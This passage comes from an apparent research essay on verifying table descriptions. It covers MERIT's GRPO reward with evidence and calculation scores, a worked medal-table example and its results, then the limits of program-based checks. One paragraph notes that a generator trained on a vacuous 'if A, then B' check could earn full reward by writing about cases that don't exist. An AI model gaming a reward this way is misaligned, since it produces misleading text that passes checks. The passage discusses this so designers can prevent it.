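Executed calculations have entered training for a related task. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, to answer questions about pictures of tables and to verify statements about them. It doesn't write descriptions of tables. The model has to cite each cell it uses by row, column and value, write out any calculation and then give its answer. The reward for GRPO is

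$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{evidence}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{calculation}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The evidence score compares the cited cells with a verified list:

$$r_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{2N_{\text{match}}}{N_{\text{cited}} + N_{\text{reference}}}$$

For the calculation score, a program runs the model's arithmetic and compares the result with that of a reference calculation. Questions without arithmetic don't use this part. If the question is how many medals Colombia won, three possible responses would score as follows:

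| Response | Evidence | Calculation | Answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites 1, 3 and 0; adds all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Cites 1, 3 and 0; leaves out the silver medals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Misreads the silver medals as 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

A reward based only on the answer would give the last two responses the same low score, although one contains a calculation error and the other a reading error.

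With images alone, the full training raised average accuracy on five datasets from 76.05% to 85.45%, and accuracy on TabFact from 77.71% to 90.08%. Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning, when table-reading practice and about 8,000 worked solutions, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and checked by GPT-5.5, raised the average to 83.34%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the answer alone brought it to 85.01%, so the extra rewards added only 0.44 points. On InfoTabs, one of the two verification datasets, the full reward did slightly worse than the answer-only reward.

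Every question in *MERIT*'s training data had a known answer, which may explain why checking the intermediate steps added little. Table descriptions have no known answer, so an executed check could matter more for them. But Jiang and colleagues also needed a verified list of cells and a reference calculation for each question. A generator that chooses its own facts would need both for every new sentence, unless the check could work without them.

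### What a program cannot settle

Some sentences have no single correct translation into a program. "Canada narrowly beat Mexico on gold medals" requires a cut-off for "narrowly", and a difference of one medal may be narrow at the Olympics but not in a three-nation contest. *Logic2Text* has a function for "roughly equal", but someone had to choose its tolerance. Mexico won three silver medals, so "Mexico won 2 silver medals" is true if it means at least two and false if it means exactly two. Most readers would take it to mean exactly two, but the program has to specify one reading.

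A statement can also pass a correct check and still mislead. GPT-OSS-120B wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 had arthritis. The code accepted this, but the wording suggests several such patients and the table has only one. Eida and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 8B to count any "if A, then B" statement as true when no row violates it, even if no row satisfies A. "If a nation won five gold medals, it won no silver medals" would pass on the medal table because no nation won five. A generator trained on this check could earn the full reward by writing about cases that don't exist. Requiring at least two matching rows would prevent this, but whoever designs the check has to anticipate the problem.

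Paraphrases are hard to translate into a program. "Canada stood on top of the podium most often" is about gold medals, but a translator can't tell that from the column names. Information from outside the table is even harder to handle. No program can check "Canada won its gold medals in front of a home crowd" against a table with no data on crowds, and if the translator drops the last phrase, the sentence will pass the check because Canada did win gold.

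A learned model is therefore still needed to write the program, judge whether it matches the sentence and handle sentences that no program can express. Judging the match needs no arithmetic. For *Logic2Text*, crowd workers did this by comparing a plain-language version of each logical form with the original sentence. An NLI classifier could make the same comparison by testing entailment in both directions, as Dušek and Kasner did with facts and texts. To catch the incorrect program at the start of this section, it would have to detect that "Canada obtained the most gold medals" doesn't entail "Canada obtained the most medals", a one-word difference that such classifiers can miss.
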